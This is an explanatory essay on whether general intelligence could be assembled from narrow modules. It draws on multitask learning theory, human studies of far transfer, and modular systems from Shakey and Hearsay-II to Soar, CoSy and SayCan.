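There are T tasks with n examples each. C_H is the complexity of the shared representation, which for a simple network is roughly the number of values set during training, and C_F is the complexity of each task's own part. The error is how much worse the learner does, on average over the tasks, than it would with the best available representation and task parts. Examples from all tasks help train the representation, so C_H is divided by nT, but only a task's own examples help train its own part, so C_F is divided by n.

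Suppose C_H is 10,000, C_F is 100, and each term must be no larger than 0.1. Then nT must be at least 1,000,000 to satisfy the limit on the first term, and n must be at least 10,000 to satisfy the limit on the second.

| Tasks trained together | Examples needed for each task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |

Training a thousand tasks together would take ten million examples, instead of the billion needed to train them separately. The saving per task stops growing at 100 tasks, because from then on the examples go towards learning what is specific to each task, which the other tasks cannot help with.

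The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that separate learners need so much data, though other proofs show that they do for some problems. Baxter found a matching lower limit for a class of yes-or-no tasks. Maurer and colleagues studied tasks in which a flat boundary divides the inputs into two classes. If each input has 10,000 dimensions and a task has only 1,000 examples, a learner that works on the task alone and has no reason to prefer some directions over others will almost always get at least 29% of new cases wrong. With enough related tasks, the difficulty depends on the number of features they share, which may be very small, rather than on the 10,000 dimensions. If the data has few dimensions, Maurer and colleagues say, learning the tasks together isn't worth the extra computation.

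### A task that was not in training

A generally intelligent system must also handle tasks it didn't train on, and the guarantee for those is much weaker. Maurer and colleagues assume that old and new tasks come at random from the same source. For a new task, the first term of their limit becomes roughly √(C_H/T). This term doesn't depend on n, so more examples of the old tasks don't reduce it. For a robot that has practised three chores a million times each, T is still 3. In the example above, 1,000 tasks give a value above 3, which guarantees nothing because the error in their set-up cannot exceed 1. It would take a million tasks to bring the term down to 0.1.

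Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) obtained a better guarantee in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* by adding a condition. The training tasks must be diverse, meaning that between them they depend on all the features a new task might need. All the old examples then count again:

error on the new task ≲ (1/ν) √((C_H + T·C_F)/(nT)) + √(C_F/m)

Here m is the number of examples of the new task, and ν measures how diverse the old tasks were. With 1,000 old tasks and 10,000 examples of each, the first square root is about 0.1. If ν is 1, a learner needs about 10,000 examples of the new task, compared with slightly over a million when starting from scratch. If ν is 0.1, the first term is above 1 and there is no guarantee, however large m is.

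Diversity matters because a learner gets information about the features only through the tasks that use them. If none of the robot's chores depended on whether an object was alive, a representation that recorded this would do no better in training than one that ignored it, so training would not favour the one that the spider requires. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) has a similar condition for learning by trial and reward. It assumes that the solution to a new task is a weighted sum of the solutions to old ones, and offers no guarantee if the task involves "totally unexplored functionalities". This allows more than the capability envelope does, since the weights can be negative or greater than one, but it still excludes anything that no earlier task involved.

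These results still leave room for assembly. The method that Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse trains the representation first, then freezes it and fits only the small new part. A finished representation that other parts use only through its outputs is much like a module. Engineers could build a speech system, a detector and an arm controller on top of one such encoder and get most of the saving without training everything at once. The formula does count against building each module from scratch on its own data, as the makers of the household robot did. The shared encoder must also be trained on many different tasks, so at least one part of the assembly would not be narrow.

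### When sharing doesn't help

The guarantees compare a learner with the best common representation. If no single representation suits all the tasks, the learner can come close to the best one and still do badly. Khan (2026) shows in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* how this can happen when a representation has limited capacity. The information it carries about each task's answers, summed over all tasks, cannot exceed its capacity plus the overlap between the answers.

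If a representation can hold 100 bits about each input, ten unrelated tasks that share it get at most 10 bits each on average, and fifty get at most 2. Tasks with overlapping answers can use the same bits, but unrelated tasks compete for them, so adding more eventually makes performance on some of them worse. Better training cannot prevent this kind of negative transfer, but engineers can enlarge the representation, give each task some private features, or share only among related tasks. This limit supports Goldfeder and colleagues' advice to use separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, though the argument is weaker when a shared network can be made bigger.

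Sharing can also go wrong when the tasks have the same right answers. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, consider a few reliable datasets among a great many noisy ones, all with the same best rule for classifying inputs. Some of the noisy datasets will by chance be consistently wrong, and these can outnumber the reliable ones. A learner that is given a ranking of the datasets by relevance to its target can get close to the best possible result, but no method can guarantee this without the ranking.

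Hanneke and Xu (2026) proved in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that making datasets larger need not reveal which ones are noisy. However many examples each dataset contains, the problem remains for some collections of datasets, although the number of datasets in their construction grows exponentially with the number of examples in each. Engineers may seldom meet this worst case, and Hanneke and Kpotufe found that pooling all the data is nearly optimal when labels contain little noise. Still, the proof shows that putting all the data into one network does not guarantee useful transfer. Sometimes the learner also needs to know which data are relevant, and an engineer or a well-informed orchestrator could supply that knowledge.

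### What an interface throws away

An assembly's modules learn about the world partly through each other, and information theory limits how well this can work. According to the data-processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information about anything the signal came from. If X is what the camera sees, Y is the fact that a task depends on, and Z is what the detector passes on after looking only at X, then

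I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average. If the detector discards something, no later module can recover it from the detector's output, however intelligent that module is.

In the spider example, the owner has already said that the spider is in the bath, so the robot needs to know where. Suppose it is equally likely to be at either end. Its location is then one bit of information, which the camera image contains. The detector's list is empty in both cases and the transcript doesn't include the location, so even the best possible orchestrator would therefore put the glass at the wrong end half the time.

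Khan's paper quantifies this disadvantage using log loss, a penalty that grows as a predictor gives less probability to what turns out to be true. The average penalty for any predictor that sees only Z is at least H(Y) − I(Z;Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before any evidence and I(Z;Y) is the information Z carries about Y. With the empty list, the minimum is 1 − 0, or one bit. Suppose engineers add a signal meaning "unknown object at this end" that is right nine times in ten. The signal carries about 0.53 bits, so the minimum penalty falls to about 0.47 bits, and the robot can choose the correct end 90% of the time. If the signal were always right, the minimum would be zero and the arm would lose nothing by not seeing the image.

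An interface is therefore harmless when it keeps all the information the task needs, that is, when I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y). The detector's list does this for fetching cups. But engineers assembling a system from modules choose the interface before they know every task the system will face. An interface is safe for every possible task only if the entire image can be reconstructed from it, and a module that receives the entire image has to do its own visual processing. Researchers have measured this kind of information loss in speech systems.

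The inequality is easy to overstate. It depends on all the information that reaches a module, so an orchestrator that can request a close-up of the bath from the detector may still get the missing information. It also concerns what a learner could know with unlimited data and computing power. With little data, a short list can be far more useful than a million pixels because it leaves out the distractions. The inequality applies inside a single network too, since its early layers also discard information. The advantage of joint training is that the arm's mistakes can change what those layers keep, but this works only for the tasks in training, so a jointly trained network may also have discarded information about the spider that a new task requires.

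### New combinations and new parts

A supporter of assembly can reply that most unfamiliar tasks are made of familiar pieces. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which a system that knows the pieces can handle every combination of them. In their example, a network received the position, type, size and colour of two shapes and had to draw them. During training, at least one of the two shapes always had a standard form. If each shape had 1,000 possible forms, the network would see 1,999 of the million possible pairs.

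They scored the drawings with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that always draws the average picture. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on the kind of picture it had trained on but −0.500 on the full range of combinations, which is worse than drawing the average every time. A network with a separate part for each shape, and a fixed rule for laying one over the other, scored 0.957 on the first test and 0.951 on the second. The ordinary network was able to draw such pictures, since it scored 0.931 on the full range after training on random pairs, but it had not learned from the original training pictures that the two shapes were independent.

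Wiedemer and colleagues proved that, apart from some technical requirements, a model that fits its training data perfectly will get all new combinations of parts right if it meets three conditions. Its training data must include every form that each part can take. Each part must also appear in enough different combinations to show everything it contributes. If one shape always covers the left half of another, for example, the model can't learn from the data what that left half looks like. The model must also combine its parts by the same rule that produced the data. Other models might succeed without meeting these conditions.

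This is probably the best mathematical support for assembly. Twenty skills allow 3.2 million five-step plans, and this result explains how a robot could carry out one it has never practised. It also counts against the assumption that one big network will recombine its knowledge unprompted. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) reports a related problem in ordinary networks, which learned special weights for certain combinations of commands even though every combination followed the same rules. Both studies predate today's large models, which may behave differently.

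The parts of the successful network trained together on whole pictures, so strictly speaking it was not an assembly. That may not matter much, since separately trained parts would give the same results if each part and the combining rule were correct. The rule is the bigger problem. Wiedemer and colleagues supplied a very simple one, laying one picture over another, but household chores need more complicated rules. A controller catching a spider may be able to lower a glass and slide a card under it, but the spider runs when the glass comes down, and the card can tip the glass. Someone has to build these effects into the orchestrator, or it has to learn them.

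The theorem also doesn't apply when a part is new. If training includes large red circles and small blue squares, a large blue square may be a new combination of known parts, but a triangle is a new part. Wiedemer and colleagues treat new parts as a separate problem, in which a model must fill gaps in what it has seen or go beyond it. Using a glass and then a postcard is a new combination for the household robot, but recognising a spider requires a part that it can't get by rearranging the old ones. How hard that part is to learn depends on whether earlier tasks have already produced the right features.

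What counts as a new part also depends on how finely a system divides the world. A spider is a new part for any module that receives only the detector's labels. A module that could use the features in the detector's inner layers might be able to treat the spider as a new combination of familiar features, such as small, dark and thin-legged.

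## Evidence from human and animal minds

Humans are the clearest example of general intelligence, so much of the case against assembling one from narrow systems depends on how human minds work. If people are general because they apply what they learn in one domain to others, then learning one skill should often make very different skills easier to learn. Psychologists have looked for this effect for more than a century and found much less of it than the argument seems to require.

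### Practice and identical elements

Schools once defended teaching Latin by claiming that it strengthened the mind in general. The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested that idea on simpler skills in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s, and were tested on similar tasks before and after. In another, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses they were better at judging rectangles, but nearly all improved less at judging other shapes.

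Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned to judge the size of rectangles might judge a triangle by comparing it with a particular rectangle. The practice helps because both tasks then use the same standard. Thorndike and Woodworth found no sign of a general power of observation that improved with use.

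They also pointed out that their method could have missed a benefit of practice. They had measured how well people did the second task, much like Taylor and Stone's jumpstart, but practice on the first task might instead have helped people learn the second one faster. For a robot learning its forty-first chore, the speed of learning matters more.

### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments on far transfer use a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

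In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave some students a story to read before they tried to solve a medical puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down many roads to meet at the fortress at the same time. Only 8% of students who had read no story solved the puzzle this way, compared with 76% of those who had read the story and knew that it might help. Another group read about a general who divided his army in the same way to put on an impressive parade. Only 49% of them solved the puzzle this way, so the students were using the general's problem as well as his solution.

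In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students memorise the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of memory. They then told some of the students that one of the stories might contain a hint. Of the 12 who were told this, 11 found the solution, compared with three of the 15 who were not, and two of those three said they had not thought to use the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later found the same advantage for people who got a hint. Without the irrelevant stories, about 40% of students found the solution unprompted. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people use analogies without help much less often when the two problems come from different domains and look different.

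Far transfer therefore takes at least two steps, noticing that an old lesson is relevant and then applying it, and people are far better at the second. They often miss the relevance, but can usually apply the lesson once somebody points them towards it. The hint didn't mention rays or tumours, so the students still had to work out that the soldiers corresponded to the rays and the fortress to the tumour.

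An assembly might be better than people at noticing when an earlier lesson applies, because an orchestrator could compare every new request with everything in its records. No student would have the patience for that. Applying the lesson is harder for the assembly. The students understood both problems in the same terms, but all the household robot has learned about fragility is a limit on grip force. If it were told to treat the spider like a wine glass, it would pick the spider up with the grip it uses for a wine glass.

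### Brain training, chess and music

Many companies sell exercises that are supposed to improve thinking in general, and supporters of chess and music lessons have made similar claims. Researchers usually test these claims by comparing a trained group with a control group. They calculate the effect size by subtracting the control group's average score from the trained group's and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, an effect size of 0.12 is about 1.8 points.

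The choice of control group matters a great deal because people who have spent weeks on brain training may try harder on the final test, or expect to do better, than people who have done nothing. An active control group spends the time on some other activity, which makes the comparison fairer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. The table gives some of their results for far transfer, such as the effect of music lessons on general mental ability or school performance.

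| Training | Effect in all studies (samples) | Effect with active controls, corrected for publication bias (samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 (44) | 0.00 (27) |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 (25) | 0.01 (15) |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | −0.02 (17) |
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.01 (3) |

Publication bias means that studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that find none. After the corrections, the average far-transfer effect across all kinds of training was 0.00, and the differences between the kinds were no larger than chance would produce. Training did produce near transfer; for example, practice at remembering one sort of list helps with similar lists.

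*Training Willpower* gives a more positive summary. It reports that four out of 16 meta-analyses of similar training found significant far transfer, but it used a looser definition, which would include better self-control after memory training. Gobet and Sala attribute such positive results to placebo effects, publication bias and chance. Their conclusion seems right for working memory and music, where there are many samples, but three samples are too few to settle much about chess.

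These studies measure how much a fairly short course helps people who already have years of varied experience, which is a narrower question than whether human learning transfers. The formula from Maurer and colleagues suggests one reason such a course might add little. In the example, the saving per task stopped growing at 100 tasks, and most seven-year-olds have learned far more than 100 things before their first chess lesson. This is only a possible explanation, because the formula describes idealised learners, but it would mean that transfer could be important early in life and hard to detect later.

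### Test scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at the age of 11. At about 70, they took ten tests of abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed. The correlations between tests were all positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.62. Psychologists call the common factor behind such correlations g, for general intelligence.

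The g factor looks like what transfer would produce, but it could have other causes. If a thousand household robots of the same model each had forty separately trained controllers, the robots with cleaner cameras and newer batteries would do better at nearly all their chores. Scores on the chores would correlate, and a statistician could extract a g factor for robots, even though no controller had learned anything from another. In people, health, genes and upbringing could similarly affect performance on many tasks. Because the g factor describes differences between people, it does not by itself show transfer, which is a change within one person.

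Schooling comes closer to a test of learning because it changes what people know. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, districts made the change at different times, so researchers could compare similar young men with different amounts of school. Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate, based on this reform, that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points. Gains seem to shrink at later stages of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites estimates of 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education, and questions whether the higher education effect is real.

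Even so, higher scores need not come from far transfer. Schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and ways of remembering things, and they give pupils a lot of practice at taking tests. Pupils may therefore improve on many tests because they were taught skills relevant to each one. Ritchie and colleagues compared statistical models in which schooling raised general intelligence (g), which in turn raised scores on all the tests, with a model in which schooling affected individual tests directly. The direct model fitted best. In that model, schooling was most strongly linked to remembering a story and had no detectable link to three tests of holding sequences in mind.

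However, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, compared children aged nine to 11 who had spent different amounts of time at school, and found that schooling raised working memory and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) as well as acquired knowledge. These gains are broader than those in the Scottish data, although the children were also sixty years younger than the Scottish participants. But children spend much of the school day keeping instructions in mind and solving unfamiliar problems, so even these gains could come from practice at similar tasks.

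### A room with a blue wall

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea of mental modules its modern form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module's main feature is informational encapsulation, which means that it uses only some of the information the organism has (Nardini, 2008). In a visual illusion, for example, someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer, because the knowledge does not reach the part of the mind that judges length.

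Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this way but that reasoning was not, because anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe. A juror who wonders whether a witness could have recognised a face at night may need to think about the phase of the moon, the bus timetable and the witness's new glasses. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor used a related argument against psychologists who believed that the whole mind was made of modules. He argued that something has to decide which module should deal with each problem, and that it must be less specialised than the modules because it has to recognise many kinds of problem. This is close to the objection that an assembly's generality is really in its orchestrator.

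Fodor also doubted that anyone knew how to build such reasoning. That doubt is now outdated, since large language models can apply very broad knowledge to a new question. But each is a network trained as a whole, so they do not show that combined modules could do the same.

Navigation experiments seemed to show a module at work. In 1986, the psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in one corner of a rectangular box, then took them out, disoriented them and put them back. The shape of the box narrowed the search to two diagonally opposite corners, which both had, for example, a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. Smells and patterns could have told the rats which corner was correct. They went to the wrong corner about as often as the correct one, although they could use smells and patterns in other tasks.

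In *Modularity and development*, Hermer and Spelke (1996) repeated the test with people in a small rectangular room with three white walls and one blue wall. A parent hid a toy in one corner, covered the child's eyes, turned the child round several times, and then let the child search. On the first attempt, six of the 16 toddlers went to the correct corner, seven to the opposite one and three elsewhere. When 16 adults did the same task with a bunch of keys, 14 chose correctly on the first attempt and all 16 did on the next two. Several explained that the keys were "just to the left of the blue wall".

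That phrase combines a direction with a colour, and Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, suspected that language made this possible. Students who searched while repeating recorded newspaper articles aloud tended to ignore the blue wall, as toddlers do, but students who copied a rhythm instead still used it. Children also began to succeed around the age when they started to say "left" and "right".

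If this explanation were right, it would help supporters of assembly more than critics. Human flexibility would come from using a common language to combine the results of separate modules, without merging the modules. Assemblies in which a language model passes text between parts have a rather similar design.

Later results make both the module and the explanation doubtful. *The Developmental Trajectories of Children's Reorientation to Global and Local Properties* notes that young children do use a coloured wall when the room is 8 by 12 feet instead of 4 by 6.25. Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe report in *Two Fields Are Better Than One* that children as young as 18 months can do this, long before they know "left" from "right". Pigeons, fish, monkeys and ants can use such features too, although many of these animals had a lot of training. Other teams found that adults did somewhat worse while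 repeating speech, but still better than chance, and that a spatial distraction had the same effect.

Twyman and colleagues favour the view that animals and people combine cues and give more weight to the more useful ones. A distant wall is a better guide to direction than a near one, which would help to explain why the size of the room matters. On this view, the toddlers in the small room had access to the colour but gave it too little weight, so these experiments are no longer good evidence that early minds consist of parts that cannot share information. They still show that having information does not guarantee using it for the task at hand. An engineer would have to fix this weighting problem differently from a missing connection.

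### Reasoning without language

People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by a stroke or other brain injury, provide another way to test whether language connects the mind's separate abilities. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, studied two people with very severe aphasia, who did no better than chance on tests of understanding sentences. Both could still work out the hidden rule that turned one list of numbers into another, and they scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of completing patterns of shapes. Consistent with this, brain scans of healthy adults showed little or no extra activity in the areas that process language when the logic became harder.

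The evidence from larger groups of patients is more mixed. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, tested 60 people who had had strokes in the left half of the brain. When asked to put pictures in order to tell a story, those with aphasia scored 35% on average and those without scored 61%, a significant difference after allowing for age, education and the amount of brain damage. The gap was smaller and not significant when they were asked to find what was missing from a picture, which needs less reasoning.

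The two findings are compatible. A group's average score can fall because injuries that damage language often damage nearby brain areas too, and adjusting for the total amount of damage does not fully correct for this. Inner speech may also help people who have it to reason. But if language were necessary for reasoning, the two people with severe aphasia could not have done so well.

But both had lost language in their forties, after decades of using it to learn. Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman called Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss that went untreated until she was 32. She had no exposure to language before then and learned only a little afterwards. She did well on several visual tasks but poorly on those that needed reasoning. A single case cannot show what caused this, since someone without language also misses most schooling and conversation. Still, a system may need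 a part to develop an ability, even if it can later use the ability without that part. Kean and colleagues did not test the role of language in learning to reason.

### A network that serves many tasks

When people solved the number-list problems, the scans showed activity in the multiple-demand network, a set of regions mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, the same regions are active when people hold things in memory, suppress a habitual response, switch attention and do many other tasks. Among other things, these regions may select and combine the steps of a complex task. *Binet's Error* describes patients with frontal damage who can understand and remember an instruction but still don't follow it, which the neuroscientist John Duncan attributes to a failure of this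 process.

Brain damage provides better evidence of cause than scans do. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, researchers gave a demanding pattern test to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially when the damage was on the right. The network does not account for everything, though. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier findings that damage to the network predicted problems with several standard tests of mental control but not with a task more like daily life.

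A brain therefore seems to have specialised parts together with something that resembles an orchestrator. Supporters of assembly can reasonably find this encouraging, and *Language and the development of spatial reasoning* (2005) defends a similar picture of modules coordinated by general-purpose systems. But the coordinating part is not narrow, as Fodor's argument about routing would lead us to expect. The parts also develop connected to each other and learn together, so a brain is not an assembly in the sense in dispute. Nor does a shared network prove transfer, because two tasks can use the same network without practice at one improving the other.

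### General without much far transfer

Supporters of combining narrow systems can answer critics by pointing out that people are generally intelligent, yet seldom transfer lessons between very different domains without help. They can conclude that general intelligence cannot depend on frequent transfer of this kind, and that a combined system that never does it may be no worse off.

Critics can reply that people reuse a few broad skills, such as language, reading and abstraction. Someone who learned to read from stories about a dog can later use a manual to repair a boiler. Stories and boilers have almost nothing in common, but both tasks involve following sentences, so reading is an identical element in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense. Each new use of it looks like near transfer or plain practice. Over a lifetime, these small steps can lead a person to tasks very different from the ones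 they first learned on.

Studies of brain training could not detect this benefit, because people in the control groups have the same broad skills. Measuring it would require comparing people who can read with people who cannot as both groups try to learn new subjects from books. The readers would very likely learn more. How much of human generality such skills explain is less clear, because none of these studies measured the separate contribution of reading or abstraction. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling may improve reasoning partly by giving people better strategies. This is consistent with the reply but does not establish it.

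Language may contribute in a different way from the one Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues proposed. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that people use it mainly to communicate. If so, language makes individuals more general by giving them access to what other people have learned. Most people who trap spiders with a glass and a postcard did not invent the method. They saw someone do it or heard about it, and a one-sentence description can replace a good deal of trial and error. Ngo points out that evolution did not train anyone to be a chief executive. People's ability to do the job is easier to understand if they have spent decades learning from others.

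The reply saves the argument against assembly only by changing its second step, which was that some unforeseen tasks require transfer between domains. If "transfer" means spontaneous far transfer, the human evidence counts against this step, because people handle many new tasks without it. The step is much more plausible if "transfer" means being able to use what was learned in one setting when acting in another, whether through a broad skill or because somebody has explained what is relevant. The students who were given the hint could do this, and so can anyone who follows a recipe.

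Supporters of assembly can accommodate that requirement by giving a broad skill to one module that serves all the others, although that module would be no narrower than the shared encoder in the mathematical results. The other modules must also be able to act on its output. People do this almost without noticing. Someone who is told that spiders' legs break easily will set the next glass down more slowly. The household robot would transcribe the same sentence perfectly but lower the glass as before.

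## Assembled systems that were built

Engineers have been joining separately made programs into larger systems since the 1960s. A working system proves that its parts and the connections between them were enough for the tasks it carried out. It is weaker evidence about whether the parts or the connections explain its success, so the few cases where builders changed one and kept the other are especially useful here.

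### Shakey

Researchers at SRI, a Californian research institute, developed the wheeled robot Shakey between 1966 and 1972. It carried a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) divides the system into five levels. The vehicle was at the bottom. Above it were simple commands, such as rolling forward or tilting the camera, and above those were preprogrammed skills, such as pushing an object or going to a place, with ways of recovering from mistakes. A planner called STRIPS chose a sequence of skills, and a program called PLANEX carried it out and monitored progress. The programs communicated through a shared model of the world, which they could read and change.

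STRIPS had a record of what must be true before Shakey could use each skill and what would be true afterwards. To get a box into the next room, for example, Shakey had to push it through the doorway. It had to be beside the box to do that, so it first had to go there. By working through such requirements, STRIPS produced plans that nobody had written. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) remarked that such tasks can require quite complex planning, although people commonly think they need little intelligence.

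The system could also learn in a limited way. After solving a problem, it could store the plan with blanks in place of the particular boxes and rooms, then fill them in differently next time. Hand-written wiring can therefore provide near transfer. This transfer worked because every plan used the same symbols for boxes, doors and rooms, so what the system learned about one box applied automatically to another.

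But the plans could only rearrange skills that engineers had supplied. Shakey had no arm, so it could not learn to lift anything by planning. The engineers also kept its surroundings very simple. They built blocks and wedges, painted them red, grey or white, and chose floor tiles with no markings that the camera could detect. They had tried black paint, but the range-finder needed surfaces that reflected light. They concluded that their first step towards a general ability to see was "very small indeed".

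### A blackboard for understanding speech

Hearsay-II, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University completed in 1976, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe 13 modules, most of them containing one kind of knowledge about speech. The modules all wrote their guesses on a "blackboard", a shared database with separate levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. No module called another directly. Each guess had a position in the recording and a credibility rating. A module joined a queue whenever a new guess it could use appeared, and a scheduler ran whichever waiting module seemed most likely to help.

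One of their examples is the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. In outline, the system handled it like this:

1. One module cut the recording into short segments and estimated how closely each matched 98 types of speech sound.
2. The new segments triggered a second module, which grouped them into possible syllables, usually with three to eight competing guesses for each.
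3. A third module looked up the syllables in a dictionary and proposed about 50 of the system's 1,011 words at each position. A rating procedure compared these words with the sounds.
4. Other modules linked neighbouring words into promising sequences and checked them against the grammar.
5. When a phrase looked good, one module listed every word that could come just before or after it, another compared those words with the recording, and a third extended the phrase.
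6. Once a complete sentence had a high enough rating, a module stopped the search, and another turned the sentence into a database query.

The individual modules were often wrong. The third one found only about 75% of the spoken words, and on average it ranked the right word between fourth and fifth, among about 20 wrong ones for the same stretch of sound. Yet the whole system produced the correct query for 21 of its 23 test sentences (91%). This was a small test with only one speaker, but using grammar and sound together corrected many errors that neither could have corrected alone.

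Erman and colleagues also tested the scheduler separately. They kept the same modules but removed the priorities, so that every module that could act did so in turn. This version got at least one word wrong in 48% of sentences. With the priorities restored, that fell to 29%, and processing took less than half the time. The result favors assembly, because the improvement came from an orchestrator that was only a hand-written formula for ranking actions, too simple to count as the intelligent part of the system.

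HARPY, a rival system from the same university, combined its knowledge of words, pronunciation and grammar in a single network of possible sounds, and searched that network for the best match. On the same test data, it misunderstood 5% of sentences, compared with 9% for Hearsay-II, and needed about a third of the computing power. Erman and colleagues thought HARPY had three advantages: it could keep more possibilities open, it had better rules for how words run together, and its makers had spent longer debugging it. Only the first has much to do with integration, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that integration helps. HARPY's network was also compiled from knowledge that people had supplied, not learned as a shared representation from several domains.

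Other researchers reused the blackboard design for tasks such as interpreting images and working out protein structures. As with AlphaZero, the method was more general than the systems it produced. Each task needed new modules, since a module that proposes syllables can't help work out a protein's structure.

### Soar and the CoSy robots

To keep more of the system from one task to the next, some researchers developed cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories and processes meant to support any task once somebody adds the relevant knowledge. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began one of the best known, Soar, in the early 1980s. Its knowledge consists of rules that propose what to do next based on the contents of a shared working memory. If the rules don't determine an action, Soar treats the choice as a new problem to solve. It then stores the answer as another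 rule, so it can act immediately when a similar choice comes up.

Soar's parts therefore share both information and the results of learning. Rosie, a later system built on Soar, learned dozens of games and puzzles from instructions in simple English. It could use a concept explained for one game in another without being taught it again. Rosie had separate memories and hand-designed connections, so its ability to transfer knowledge between tasks counts against the claim that wiring can never supply transfer. As with Shakey, the transfer depended on a common set of symbols. A teacher could define "three in a row" for noughts and crosses and not repeat it for the next game, because Rosie received both games as pieces and locations.

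Getting knowledge into such systems took a lot of work. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in a large training exercise in 1997, had more than 5,000 rules that developers had to write for that job. Soar also left most seeing and moving to other programs, which learned little or nothing from its rules.

CoSy, a European project that ran from 2004 to 2008, combined vision, speech, planning and movement in working robots. One of them, PlayMate, had an arm and a camera and talked to people about objects on a table. Each group of modules had its own small blackboard, and a separate component, the binder, identified entries about the same thing. If the vision modules posted an entry for a red object on the left and the language modules posted one for "the red thing", the binder compared their features and linked them. The planner could then act on a request involving that object.

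The links also allowed one module to learn from another. When a person said that an object was red, the binder connected the word to the object in the camera's view, and the vision module adjusted its own model of red. The household robot cannot make a similar adjustment when somebody tells it that spiders' legs break easily. But PlayMate's designers had decided in advance that the vision module could learn a few properties from language, such as colour and simple shape, and had built a channel for this. A channel from language to grip force would have been another engineering project. Even five modules allow 20 such channels, counting both directions between each pair, and the builders have to know in advance what form the information in each one would take.

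### A language model as the orchestrator

In 2022 and 2023, several teams replaced much of this hand-written wiring with large language models. Unlike Hearsay-II's scheduler or STRIPS, these models had learned about far more domains than most of the components they connected.

Socratic Models, from Google in 2022, used written language as the interface between models. To caption an image, one model scored how well each entry in long lists of places and objects matched it. The system put the best matches into a prompt, a language model wrote several captions, and the first model picked the one that fitted the image best. None of the models needed retraining. The system could also answer questions about a long first-person video by turning it into a written diary for a language model to read. The language model couldn't go back to the video, so it couldn't recover details the diary left out,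 such as where someone had left their keys.

SayCan, a Google robot from the same year, had several hundred short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step. A separately trained part of the controller estimated how likely the skill was to work from where the robot was, and SayCan multiplied the two:

score = usefulness of the step × chance that it will work

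Suppose someone says they spilled a drink. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. But the robot can't see a sponge, so its chance of success might be 0.1 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot goes to look for a sponge.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed it 74% of the time. Both the language model and the estimates of each skill's chance of success contributed to this result. With an older language model and the same skills, the figures were 70% and 61%. With the newer model but without those estimates, the robot planned correctly 67% of the time. The robot also had its language model's weaknesses, such as trouble with requests that contained "not". It could do nothing outside its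 list of skills, so gripping something more gently would have required new training.

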